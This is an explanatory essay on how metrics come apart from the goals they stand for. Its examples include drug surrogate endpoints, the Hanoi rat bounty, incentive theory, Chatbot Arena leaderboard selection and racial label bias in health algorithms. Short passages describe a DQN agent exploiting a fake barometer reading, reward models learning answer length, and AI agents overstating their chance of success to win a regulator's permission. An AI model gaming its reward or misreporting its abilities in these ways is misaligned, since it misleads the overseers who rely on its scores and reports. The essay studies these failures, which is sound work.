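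Drug companies had meanwhile been developing drugs that raise HDL. Torcetrapib raised it by about 70%, but more of the patients who took it died, which researchers blamed on side effects unrelated to cholesterol. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by 30% but did not benefit patients. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of a third drug, evacetrapib, in 12,092 patients. After three months, HDL had risen by 133% in patients on the drug and by 1.6% in those on placebo. By the end of the trial, 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% of those on placebo had died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed hospital treatment for related heart problems.

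The evacetrapib trial is very close to metric manipulation, but it isn't a pure case because the drug also cut LDL by 31%, which should have prevented some heart attacks if LDL causes them. Perhaps a median of 26 months on the drug was too short for that effect to show. The researchers knew that the correlation might not be causal, and they used the trial to find out.

Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and regulators approved drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave 1,498 heart attack survivors either a placebo or one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide. After an average of ten months, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die of an arrhythmia, according to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, which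 *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines as a treatment improving a marker associated with better outcomes but making the outcome itself worse.

Manipulating the metric alone would not produce that result, because it leaves the goal unchanged. The diagram also needs an arrow from the action to the goal that bypasses the metric. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a treatment may affect survival only through a marker, partly through it, or by a completely separate route. In the heartbeat trial, the drugs did more harm by another route than any good they did by suppressing extra beats.

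These are famous failures, so they don't show how common the problem is. Cancer drugs give a better idea. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant a drug accelerated approval based on a marker such as tumour shrinkage, and the company then has to confirm the benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that 34 of 102 confirmatory trials found a significant change in overall survival. The other 68 were not all failures, because a trial can miss a real effect or a drug can help in other ways. Of the 98 trials that could be scored on a European scale of clinical benefit, 46 scored high. Still, these drugs were all approved based on a marker, and most of the confirmatory trials did not show that patients lived longer.

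Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built an AI example that Garrabrant had been unable to think of. A simulated dog in Scotland wants to walk in the sun without its coat. High air pressure makes sunshine likely, and the dog can see a barometer but not the pressure itself. The barometer also has a button that makes it read high. Ashton trained two standard reinforcement-learning programs, A2C and DQN, which learn by trial and error from rewards, to control the dog. In the simplest version, the best strategy was to wait for a genuine high reading. A2C learned this in all ten training runs, but DQN learned in all ten to press the button and go out without a coat, and earned about half as much reward.

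DQN did press the button and get wet during training, so it had the experience it needed. Ashton attributes its mistake to learning from a store of past moments that did not record whether the dog had just pressed the button, which left DQN unable to tell genuine high readings from false ones. When Ashton let the program see the pressure itself, the mistake disappeared. This was a toy problem with default settings, and A2C's success shows that the error is avoidable, but a user would have had no reason to expect it from DQN.

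Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may learn to score length, and training against it would then produce longer answers that are no better. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) tested three reward model designs on data with a built-in confounder, where the type of prompt completely determined the objective by which answers were judged. On new examples that broke this pattern, the accuracy of all three fell to just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. They did better when the training data contained more exceptions to the pattern, and a design that learned to represent the text separately from the objective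 made better use of those exceptions.

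## How people judged by a metric change what it measures

On the incentive account, the gap widens because other people have a stake in the metric's result. A company that surveys the wind does not face this problem, because the wind has no goals. Pupils, contractors and firms on a league table benefit from a high score and can change what they do to get one. Anyone who has goals of their own and can respond to the metric in this way is an *agent*.

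Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. That is only partly true of Britain in the 1970s, because the banks and borrowers who inflated M3 had no interest in the figure itself. The account fits the Texarkana contractors much better, because their pay depended on the test scores.

Failures of this kind make up the fourth of Manheim and Garrabrant's classes, *adversarial Goodhart*. The name is a little misleading, because the agent only needs to want something different from what the regulator wants, and need not wish the regulator harm. In some of their cases the regulator rewards the agent for a high metric, and in the others the agent exploits the regulator's choice without being offered a reward.

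### An agent who selects first

Manheim and Garrabrant name one model after Campbell. In it, an agent selects some cases before the regulator does, knowing which metric the regulator will use:

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X.

The subscripts stand for regulator and agent, and X is again the error in the regulator's metric. An example shows why an agent would want to multiply its goal by that error.

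Suppose a manager hires by interview score, M_R. The score is the sum of a candidate's suitability for the job, G_R, and their polish in interviews, X, which makes no difference to the work. A recruiter draws up the shortlist and wants friends to get the jobs, so the value the recruiter places on a candidate, G_A, is 1 for a friend and −1 for a stranger. Suitability is 40 or 60, polish is −10, 0 or 10, and every combination is equally common among friends and strangers.

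The recruiter shortlists the candidates with the highest M_A, which is 10. These are friends with good polish (1 × 10) and strangers with poor polish (−1 × −10). Half of the shortlist are friends, as in the whole pool, and the strangers on it are just as suitable as the friends. An auditor who compared the two groups' sizes and qualifications would find no favouritism.

The manager then hires everyone who scores at least 50. The friends on the list score 50 or 70 and the strangers 30 or 50, so two thirds of those hired are friends. If the manager raises the threshold to 60, everyone hired is a friend. With a threshold of 50, the average suitability of those hired is 53.3, slightly below the 55 it would have been if the manager had interviewed the whole pool. The recruiter left out everyone with ordinary polish, so the remaining scores depend more on polish than scores in the whole pool do.

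Until the manager acts, M_A is useless to the recruiter because it doesn't correlate with friendship. Manheim and Garrabrant make this point about their model for any average value of X, but the point holds only if X averages zero, as polish does here.

### Bounties and cobra effects

When the regulator rewards an agent for a high metric, the agent pursues the metric in addition to its old goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures *cobra effects*, after a story about colonial India. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. The story is poorly documented, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it only supposedly historical.

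A bounty on rats in French colonial Hanoi is better documented. The historian Michael Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that he published an article about it in 2003, and he gives more detail in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018). The French feared that ships and trains from China would bring plague, and rats were breeding in the city's new sewers. Vann found more than a hundred sheets in the colonial archives recording how many rats were killed each day in the spring and summer of 1902. The daily totals began at 500 and at one point passed 20,000. Other archives, memoirs and medical records helped him explain the figures.

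The authorities in Hanoi paid roughly a penny for each rat. They asked for only the tails because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They then found villagers farming rats for the bounty, and later a trade that brought in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's *normal* cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator ignored, often because it had never varied. Nobody had farmed rats before the bounty, so the French had no reason to allow for farms. A tail from a farmed or smuggled rat was not evidence that there were fewer rats in the sewers, and a tail cut from a live rat was not even evidence that a rat had died. Vann describes a lot of fraud, but he does not say that Hanoi ended up with more rats, as India supposedly did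 with cobras.

In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent leaves the cases as they are and chooses among them. Campbell describes an American employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

Campbell also mentions rumours that some programmes for struggling pupils admitted only those with the lowest scores on a first test. This exploits regression to the mean. In the earlier example, where luck and attainment contributed equally to the marks and the average was 60, a pupil who scored 40 has an expected attainment of 50, and so will score 50 on average on a second test. The programme can then report a gain of ten marks even if it taught the pupils nothing.

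### Paying for one task out of two

An honest and hard-working agent can also widen the gap by spending time on what raises the metric. Suppose each hour of teaching adds 1 point to a class's test score and 1 unit to its learning, while each hour of drilling on past questions adds 2 points and 0.2 units. If a teacher moves ten hours from teaching to drilling, those hours add 20 points to the score instead of 10, but only 2 units of learning instead of 10. The teacher would have to drill for 50 hours to match what the pupils learn in ten hours of teaching, so a bonus for high scores could reduce learning even if it persuades the teacher to work longer, which is the usual argument for offering one.

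Whether the teacher drills depends on the size of the bonus and on how much the teacher values learning. Suppose the bonus is p pounds a point and the teacher values each unit of learning at v pounds. An hour of teaching is then worth p + v to the teacher, and an hour of drilling is worth 2p + 0.2v, so drilling is the better choice when p is more than 0.8v. A bonus below that level might lead to some extra hours of teaching and do no damage, but with a bonus above it the teacher spends every hour drilling.

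The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out a general theory of this problem to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even where employers have good measures of output. In earlier theory, the main reason to limit performance pay was that output depends partly on luck and workers dislike an uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered another reason, which is that most jobs include several tasks and paying for one affects the others.

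In their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer can measure only the first, and pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of it. If risk doesn't matter to the agent, and the agent does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each effort is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much each extra unit of effort on the first task raises the agent's marginal cost of effort on the second, and C₂₂ is how much each extra unit of effort on the second task raises that same marginal cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of t₂ that the agent gives up for each extra unit of t₁. The employer should therefore pay what the measured effort is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. If a unit of basic skills is worth 1, a unit of critical thinking is worth 2, and each unit of the first displaces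 half a unit of the second, the best bonus is zero. If each unit displaces more than half a unit, the employer would do best to penalise high scores.

The formula can also give a larger bonus. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach critical thinking, C₁₂ is negative and α should be higher than B₁. Critics and supporters of performance pay for teachers may therefore disagree mostly about whether teaching one makes it harder or easier to teach the other.

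Holmstrom and Milgrom model a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful the work is, and without any care the job is worth nothing. For a fixed fee, the builder will work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix. If the owner adds any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends no time on care and the job is worthless. A penalty for speed also fails, because the builder then spends no time on speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even for a builder who is happy to take risks.

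This depends heavily on the builder's indifference. The teacher in the earlier example cared about learning, so a small bonus did no harm. A builder who took some pride in the work, or hoped for recommendations, could probably accept a modest bonus for finishing on time without neglecting everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that weak incentives can be best, and how strong an employer can safely make them depends on what else leads workers to do the unmeasured work.

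Some real contracts fit the theory. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants when Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise very similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees benefit if their restaurant keeps its value, so they have a reason to look after it while they try to increase sales, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack that reason. This explains the pattern well, but it does not show that sales bonuses had damaged any restaurants.

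Campbell cites studies that report the damage output targets did in Soviet industry. Several figures summarised a factory's output reasonably well until planners made them official targets. A nail factory would make its largest nails when the target specified weight, and its smallest when the target specified the number of items. Targets for the value of output led factories to make a single product, because retooling for another would interrupt production. In each case the factory produced what the planners counted, but customers could not get the goods they needed.

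### Changing the cause or only the indicator

Computer scientists call a related problem *strategic classification*. A regulator announces a rule for sorting people, who can change the features that the rule uses. Each person does so if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money it takes. The regulator knows this and chooses the rule accordingly.

Suppose the university admits applicants with at least 80 marks and, luck aside, an applicant's mark equals their attainment unless they are coached. Coaching raises marks without adding to attainment, and every applicant would pay for up to ten extra marks to get a place. Everyone with an attainment of 70 or more will then get in. If the university raises the threshold to 90, only applicants with an attainment of 80 or more will get in. These are exactly the people it wanted, but those with an attainment between 80 and 90 have paid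 for coaching that taught them nothing, and their marks overstate their attainment.

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove a similar result for an agent, such as an AI system, that reports its chance of succeeding at a task and needs a regulator's permission to try. The agent faces a penalty for inaccurate reports. Suppose an agent that believes its chance is p and reports r expects to lose (p − r)² by misreporting, and permission is worth 0.09 to it. The regulator wants to approve agents whose chance is at least 0.5. If it requires a report of at least 0.8, an agent at 0.5 expects to lose 0.3², or 0.09, by claiming 0.8, so it breaks even. Agents above 0.5 will therefore report at least 0.8, and agents below 0.5 will not. The regulator makes the right decision about every agent, even though some reports are inaccurate.

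Raising the threshold works in both examples because inflating a score by a given amount is equally hard for every agent, and the regulator knows how hard it is. If rich applicants can buy 20 extra marks and poor ones can buy none, a threshold of 90 admits rich applicants with an attainment of 70 and rejects poor ones with 89, and no single threshold corrects this. Raising the threshold also fails if passing is worth too much. In Lovén and Tarkoma's setting, an agent with a 0.5 chance of success loses only 0.25 by claiming to be certain of it, so if permission is worth more than that, even a threshold of 1 will not keep out every agent whose chance is below 0.5.

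If applicants can instead raise their marks only by studying, someone who would have scored 70 studies until they reach 80, and their attainment really is 80. The university gets more good applicants, and it would be a mistake to raise the threshold to offset their efforts. In the causal diagram, studying has an arrow to attainment, which is part of the university's goal and has an arrow to the mark. Coaching has an arrow straight to the mark, so it raises the mark without raising attainment.

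Most people and organizations judged by a metric can raise it either by improving what it stands for or by changing only how it is recorded, and they tend to choose whichever takes less effort for each point gained. A hospital with a waiting-time target, for instance, can treat patients sooner or record their waits differently. Because the metric improves either way, finding out which happened requires a second measurement that the hospital had no reason to prepare for.

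### Test scores and citation counts

In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found that the contractors had been teaching the answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils in her geography classes answers to the state's basic skills tests to improve her own performance rating. In both cases, people clearly changed only the indicator. Known cases show what some people do under pressure, but not how many do it or how much scores rise as a result. Campbell also noted that people were still arguing about tutoring on similar questions from other tests. This is harder to classify because it may teach pupils some of the subject.

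A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, but they don't have 21 papers with at least 21 each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and it now affects hiring, promotion and funding. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) tested how well it matches scientists' standing among their peers. The study traced the publications and citations of 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics), year by year, in two databases. It measured reputation by counting awards such as Nobel Prizes and memberships of national academies. About three quarters of the researchers had none.

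They then compared the ranking by h-index with the ranking by awards using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings put every pair of scientists in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For physicists in the Scopus database, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average across all fields and both databases fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

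Authorship had changed over the same period. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large research consortia list every member on every paper, and all of a paper's citations count toward each member's h-index. When Koltun and Hafner divided each paper's citations by its number of authors and recalculated the index, its average correlation with awards did not fall (0.28 in 1989, 0.32 in 2019). Consortia cannot be the whole explanation, because the ordinary h-index's correlation with awards also fell among researchers who averaged no more than 100 co-authors per paper.

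Some of the decline may come from how Koltun and Hafner chose their sample. Selecting people by their citations weakens the correlation between citations and anything else among those selected, as with the top 1% of scorers earlier. This probably affects the later years more, because Koltun and Hafner chose researchers by their citation totals at the end of the period. But the corrected index showed no similar decline in the same sample, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

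The h-index is therefore a much weaker indicator of reputation than it was, but Koltun and Hafner do not show that anyone gamed it. A consortium may list thousands of authors because its experiments need thousands of people. Scientists who add each other's names to papers to collect citations would produce the same pattern, and these data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The decline came after universities and funders began to use the index, which is at least consistent with scientists responding to incentives.

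### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for AI language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Developers have good reason to want a high score, because journalists and the industry follow the ranking closely.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard using records of two million of these contests. They found that developers could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they released. Among the versions tested privately from January to March 2025, they identified 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer that releases its highest scorer is also selecting for luck, as in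 the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a non-causal cobra effect, because the developer improves its score by choosing among versions rather than changing them.

To see how much luck affected scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied correctly that the two margins of error overlap, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

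Singh and colleagues' simulations give larger gains, but these are less convincing. A summary of their findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. This is right about the part of the gain that comes from luck. If a model collects as many votes after its release as before, a lucky 20 points shrinks to about 10. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the audit's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena's leaderboard.

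### When the response is a real improvement

LMArena also objects, more generally, that any sizeable gain in score has to come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. A similar argument could be made for many metrics. If a school responds to a test by teaching more mathematics, or a factory responds to a target by wasting less steel, the metric has had the effect the regulator hoped for.

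The incentive account predicts that agents will look for the easiest way to raise their score, and sometimes the easiest way is to do better work. In the teacher example, a bonus below 0.8v could raise both the score and the learning. A developer that tests 27 genuinely different versions will tend to find one that people like more, as well as one that was lucky. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model of theirs, which scored 1059 and 1097. The margins of error overlap here too, so the 38-point gap may be partly luck and partly a real difference.

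New votes remove the luck, but they cannot establish whether a model that pleases voters more is a better model. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organisers said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. They also promised to add the version that Meta had released to the public. A high score for the customised version could have accurately measured voters' preferences and still given the public little information about the model they could download.

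Singh and colleagues also tried training models on data from the leaderboard. As they raised its share of the training mixture from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 test prompts resembling those on the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. If it does carry over, the training probably improved the models for a company that wants to answer the kinds of request people type into Chatbot Arena, but for a buyer who reads the ranking as a measure of general ability, most of the rise would widen the gap between the ranking and that ability.

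## When the metric was wrong before anyone optimised it

In the examples of the windmills, the cholesterol drugs and the coached pupils, the gap widened only after somebody acted. A metric can also be wrong from the start. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, is less accurate for some patients because patients' skin differs. This has produced systematic racial bias in the readings, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. The readings would be just as wrong if no doctor used them to make decisions.

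A predictive algorithm learns from past cases with a recorded outcome, called its *label*. *Label bias* is the error that arises when the label differs systematically from the outcome of interest, often by group. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer (2021) argue that algorithms trained to predict a mismeasured label can reproduce racial bias and scale it up. They present this as one mechanism of algorithmic bias, distinct from the others and harder to detect. They don't classify the ways metrics fail, and their argument doesn't require decisions to feed back into the data.

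Their title alludes to a 1975 essay by the management scholar Steven Kerr, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Kerr argued that organisations often reward one behaviour while hoping for another, as when a university wants good teaching but promotes people for their research. The professors then respond to the reward, much like the teacher who drills pupils on past questions. Someone who has an algorithm predict A, usually because A is easier to count, and expects B makes the same mistake as Kerr's organisations. The algorithm differs from the professors because it has no interests and does not neglect B to save effort.

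### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms cover about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. They had access to its inputs, its predictions and what later happened to the patients, a combination outside researchers rarely get.

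The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. It does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its programme, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The hospital's goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and its metric was predicted cost.

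Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier research associates a gap in average blood sugar as large as the one between the two groups with a 30% difference in mortality.

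The scores were misleading because the hospital's Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

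Simple averages would have hidden all this. The average Black patient in the sample cost more than the average White patient ($8,442 against $7,540) because Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20. A manager who compared only the average costs might have concluded that the hospital was spending generously on its Black patients.

To estimate how much the error affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the disparity more than it forecasts what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses in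 the year that the algorithm had to predict.

### Why a check on cost finds nothing wrong

The standard test for such an algorithm is calibration, which here means comparing predicted costs with actual costs at each level of the score. The algorithm did well. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5%, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients' costs were slightly higher in both cases, so someone checking for bias against them would have found very little.

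As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $1,500 to a Black patient's. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will give the same score, $6,000, to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. Both predictions are correct, so the calibration check will show no error.

In a simple model, a patient with H conditions has a cost of C = aH, where a is the amount spent per condition and differs between the groups. Patients with a score of r have r/a conditions. At any given score, Black patients therefore have a(White)/a(Black) times as many conditions as White patients, or 4/3 times as many in the example. This ratio does not depend on the accuracy of the predictions, so a more accurate algorithm would not change the disparity. Label bias differs in this way from the noise in North Carolina's school scores,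 where several years of data gave a much better estimate than one.

The check would fail even with unlimited data. A second hospital could have the same score and cost for every patient, yet spend $2,000 per condition regardless of race, if its Black patients were healthier than those at the first. The two hospitals' records of scores, costs and race would be identical, so no test using only those records could show which one was underspending. That would require a separate measurement of illness, which Obermeyer and colleagues had.

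The same limitation applies to tests of fairness in other fields. A 2018 paper by Loftus and colleagues, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, discusses calibration and equalised odds. Equalised odds tests whether people with the same outcome are equally likely to get a correct prediction whatever their group. Loftus and colleagues point out that an algorithm can pass either test while preserving a bias in the recorded outcomes. If police are more willing to decide that people from minorities have broken their parole, an algorithm can pass by predicting those decisions accurately.

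### The same patients with a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They tested each algorithm on the third of the data they had kept out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

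| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. They made up 11.9% of the whole sample. The researchers describe the three algorithms' performance on the other outcomes as notably similar. That seems too favourable to the cost label, since the patients chosen by predicted illness had about 40% more of the chronic conditions than those chosen by predicted cost (14.8% of the total against 10.5%).

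Even a hospital that cared only about money should have preferred to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. There is a respectable case for predicting total costs, because the programme was partly meant to save money and patients who are going to be expensive might offer the largest savings. If cost is the goal, it isn't a proxy, and the algorithm predicted the right thing. The Texarkana contractors defended their test scores in much the same way. But according to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Changing the label to avoidable costs was enough to raise the Black share of the group to 21.0%.

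The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

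That result also helps to rule out a rival explanation based on noise in the scores. Kelley's equation implies that if two patients have the same noisy score, the one from the sicker group is probably sicker. Black patients were sicker on average and the algorithm did not use race, so some of their excess illness at each score could have arisen even with a good label. Changing the label should have left most of that portion in place, but only 16% of the total excess remained.

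The new label is also flawed, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it, and patients who seldom see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. If Black patients have less access to care, the count of conditions probably understates their illness too, and the real disparity may have been larger than 26.3%. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, but neither cost nor a count of conditions can establish this.

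Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each score band, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

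### Outcomes that depend on who gets tested

Before this study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure neither inputs nor outcomes perfectly, so an algorithm may reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgement. In one of their examples, an algorithm that predicts strokes, the useful predictors included an earlier accidental injury, sinusitis and colon cancer screening.

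None of these has much to do with the blood supply to the brain. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* explains them as signs that a patient uses a lot of health care. A stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks help and a doctor orders the right test and makes the diagnosis. People who go to the doctor about their sinuses are more likely to have their strokes diagnosed.

Suppose 2% of frequent users of health care have a stroke in a given year, and doctors record 90% of those strokes. Suppose also that 2.5% of infrequent users have one, but doctors record only 60%. The records will show strokes for 1.8% of the frequent users and 1.5% of the infrequent ones. An algorithm trained on those records will rank the frequent users as higher risk, even though the infrequent users are more likely to have a stroke.

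The omissions can also differ by race. Researchers can often infer afterwards that a patient had a stroke, even when the first doctor missed it. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) used this to study emergency departments in Florida, and found that doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. An algorithm trained only on the strokes doctors caught would probably understate Black patients' risk.

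Many medical algorithms learn from labels that are only a doctor's opinion, such as an eye specialist's grading of a retinal photograph. Obermeyer (2023) argued in a lecture that this approach automates human judgement and will replicate the health system's problems on a larger scale. For heart disease, Obermeyer proposes predicting the result of a physical test instead, such as whether a catheter finds a blocked coronary artery. That removes the doctor's opinion from the result, but a doctor still decides who gets the test, and 98–99% of the patients never had it. Those patients have no label, so researchers have to look for signs of a heart attack that doctors missed, or for patients who were assigned to testing more or less at random.

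A different label can also reduce a disparity that the usual measure leaves unexplained. Mullainathan's *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* describes a study of knee osteoarthritis, whose severity doctors grade from X-rays on a standard scale. Disadvantaged patients report more pain than others, even when their X-rays have the same grade, which seems to suggest that the extra pain comes from something other than the knee, such as stress.

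The researchers trained their algorithm to predict how much pain patients reported, using only the X-ray, instead of training it to reproduce the doctors' grades, which would have been the obvious choice. When they compared patients whose knees the algorithm rated as equally severe, much of the unexplained difference in pain disappeared. Mullainathan concludes that the cause was in the knees and that the standard grades were missing it. This conclusion depends on the algorithm having found real damage. If it could somehow recognise disadvantaged patients from their X-rays, it might predict more pain for them without having found anything wrong with the joint.

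Patients' reports of pain were apparently a better label than the grade for this purpose, because the goal was to explain the patients' pain and the grading scale had left out some of its causes. Many doctors would trust the grade more, since reports of pain are subjective.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving an algorithm more data can make its predictions worse when the label it is trained on is biased. Developers often include all the data they have because they assume that useful information will improve the predictions and useless information will do no harm. The paper's main example is an algorithm that advises judges on whether an arrested person is likely to commit another crime. Nobody can observe all crimes, so developers train such algorithms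 to predict arrests.

Suppose that police make an arrest for half of the offences in a heavily policed district and for a quarter of those elsewhere. Two people, the first living in that district and the second outside it, have three past arrests each, so the first has probably committed 6 offences and the second 12. Suppose also that people with a record average 8 offences in both places, and that each person's future offending will fall halfway between their own past and that average. The first person will then commit fewer offences than the second (7 compared with 10) but can expect more arrests (3.5 compared with 2.5).

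An algorithm that uses only past arrests will predict 3 arrests for each person. If it also accounts for where they live, it will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and a judge who takes arrests as a guide to crime will detain the wrong person.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result about this. Start with a model trained on the label, and add one more feature. Let V be the extra variation that the feature introduces into the predictions, and let K be the average covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among people who looked identical to the old model. Adding the feature changes the mean squared error, as a prediction of the true outcome, by

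V − 2K.

The feature helps only if K is more than half of V. In the example, V is 0.25 and K is −0.75, so the error rises by 1.75. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise with an average of zero, K equals V. The error then changes by −V, and because V can't be negative, extra information never hurts. The usual advice is sound for labels with this kind of noise, but it can fail when labels are biased.

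Applying the result is harder, because K depends on an outcome that nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, but had to simulate who went on to offend. The data therefore could not show whether including location would improve the predictions. Leaving it out was better if, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

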